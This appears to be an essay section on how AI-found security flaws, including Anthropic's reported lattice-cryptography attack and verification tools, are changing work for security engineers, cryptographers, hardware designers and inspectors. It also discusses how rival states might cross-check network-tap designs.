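Repairs seem to go faster when the company that finds a flaw also owns the system. In *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), EconoTimes reports the company's figure for its own systems. An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 629. But it suggests that AI could let a frontier company's security team do far more work without growing. People who secure someone else's software still have to persuade the owner to act.

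In the short term, the extra flaws have created jobs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair what Mythos had found, about eight times as many people as Chaver found working on AI infrastructure security. The article also links recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to rushed repairs. Engineers who can change a working system without stopping it are therefore worth more than before, and AI security employers have to compete with banks to hire them.

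### What happened in cryptography

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography obtained with unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use grids built from repeating blocks, which makes them more efficient. Claude found a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

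Cryptographers judge an attack partly by how fast its cost grows as the problem gets bigger. If $n$ is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays the same, the cost of this attack grows as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $O$ hides a constant. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the cost from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{81}$. For an attack that needs $2^n$ steps, the same change raises it from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

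The actual attack requires far more computation than this simplified version. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while $n$ stays fixed at 256, so they don't follow the pattern in which the attack does best. The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

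Other results in the collection strengthen the case for lattices without the block structure. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the work checked in Lean, a proof assistant. Even with a correct proof, it was unclear whether anyone using the standards should worry. Several members of the group received the results on 16 November and needed about two weeks to answer that question, using AI to reduce the resources the attack requires and to estimate them.

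A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards.

This is a warning to students who hope to make a career of finding attacks by hand. But organisations now have to replace old cryptography sooner than they planned. CIRG also wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, and engineers to build systems whose cryptography they can replace quickly. Cryptographers who can design protocols, or work out what a new attack means for a real device, should have plenty to do.

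Verification designers would find CIRG's advice about replacement hard to follow. The permanent program that starts secure boot may accept only one kind of signature, and if someone breaks that scheme, an update can't fix the chip. Making the program replaceable gives an attacker another way in. Someone has to choose between these risks before the factory makes the chip.

Researchers outside the big companies may also find the best tools less helpful. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and a university researcher testing a verification scheme might look much like an attacker. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026)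 argues for stress-testing cryptography.

### Cheap proofs need good specifications

Formal verification used to be slow because people had to write most of the proofs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that this shaped existing tools, because researchers chose problems that a computer could solve automatically or a doctoral student could finish in about a year. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, specialists can try to prove much larger claims, such as that a whole word processor is immune to one type of attack.

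Specialists still have to decide what to prove. Suppose an AI tool proves that a network tap sends only correct hashes. The tap could still leak a secret by sending some hashes slightly early and others slightly late. The proof would still be valid because the specification didn't cover timing. AI could probably suggest adding it, but the two governments would still have to agree on how much leakage to tolerate, since eliminating it may be impossible.

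Specialists disagree about how long specifications will remain hard to write. The essay points out that the purpose of old software often survives only in emails, bug reports and people's memories, where an AI agent may never see it. One reply argues that this won't matter much in the long term, because AI will redesign whole systems around simpler goals instead of replacing one old component at a time. Another argues that some specifications are already easy to write, such as a rule that programs inside a sealed area cannot change files outside it.

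Verification equipment is mostly among the easier cases, because it is new and has a narrow purpose. Specialists may therefore spend less time on each tap and more on the rules for whole data centres. The essay also proposes a course of two or three months to teach software engineers to use AI proof tools, including how to recognise when the statement proved is worthless. If such courses work, formal verification will be easier to enter, and skill at writing proofs by hand will be less valuable.

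### Installing and inspecting equipment

Anthropic's figures cover open-source software, so they are weak evidence of how well AI designs or tests hardware. Hardware engineers may not be safe from replacement, though, because they do a lot of their work on a computer. An FPGA circuit starts as text, much like a program, and engineers can test it in a simulator before loading it onto a chip. An AI tool can write the text, run the simulator and try again.

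A funder could measure how good the tools are by having one design an active warden, a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Nobody has yet built one on an FPGA. An experienced engineer would work from the same specification, and both would have a month. Independent testers would then try to smuggle data past both designs without knowing which was which.

Someone also has to install and test the finished device. If two technicians took half a day on each of the roughly 150 FPGAs in Cankaya's estimate, a data centre would need 1,200 hours of work, and fifty would need about 33 person-years. Engineers design the tap only once, so reducing the design work would shift the field's needs towards technicians and inspectors.

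AI could help inspectors check a supply chain, for example by comparing microscope images of a chip with its published layout. But a dishonest supplier could send genuine chips for testing and altered ones for installation, so inspectors would have to choose the samples themselves and track every chip until it is installed. Robots may eventually do some of this work, but a state that distrusts its rival's software might also not want its rival's robots near its servers.

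### Will there be fewer junior jobs?

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, who thought senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors did. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted it and built on it until someone had to rewrite it all. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

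This is weak evidence. One person conducted all 23 interviews, which gave only impressions, mostly from people outside security and hardware. The interviews also took place months before Anthropic launched Glasswing. Better tools may now make fewer of the mistakes that juniors miss, or do more of the checking that employers valued seniors for.

Anthropic's backlog might create junior jobs. Reproducing a reported flaw and confirming that it is real seems suitable for a supervised beginner, although Anthropic has hired specialist firms to do it. If employers stop taking on juniors, the shortage of supervisors will get worse.

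Beginners can practise the skill that the interviewees found lacking, for example by asking an AI tool to write an update system for a small device, then finding its flaws themselves and publishing them with the repairs. That would show an employer more than working code would.

### Would a rival state accept a device that the other side's AI had checked?

Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a tap that an American AI had approved. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in current cryptography before they told the public, and are keeping the details secret. Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether the US government also knew of a flaw in the tap. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese design.

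A formal proof is easier to accept than an assurance because the other side can check it with its own software. It doesn't matter which AI wrote the proof, as long as the checking software works and the specification covers what both sides care about. But checking software can have soundness bugs, which can make it accept a false claim as proved. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes how its author used an AI model to search several popular tools for these bugs and found confirmed ones in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but not in ACL2. The two states could therefore each write a checker and accept a proof only if it passed both. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the manufactured device matched the design.

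For anything the proofs don't cover, each state could search the design with its own AI. To compare results fairly, they might borrow a method from Anthropic, which publishes a hash of each finding in its ledger before the details. They could exchange hashes of their lists of findings and then reveal the lists together, so that neither could edit its own after seeing the other's.

The overlap would give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one state finds $a$ flaws, the other finds $b$, and $m$ appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

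$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If one list has 20 flaws, the other has 15, and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 30. Together, the states have found 25 different flaws, so about five probably remain undiscovered.

This works only if the two searches are independent. Similar AI models may find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The essay cites a third-hand report that when one group of exploit sellers finds a flaw, a dozen others find it within a day or two using the same models. A state could also leave its most useful discovery off the list. The hashes can't prevent that, so the tap's owner would still want to see a copy of everything that leaves it.
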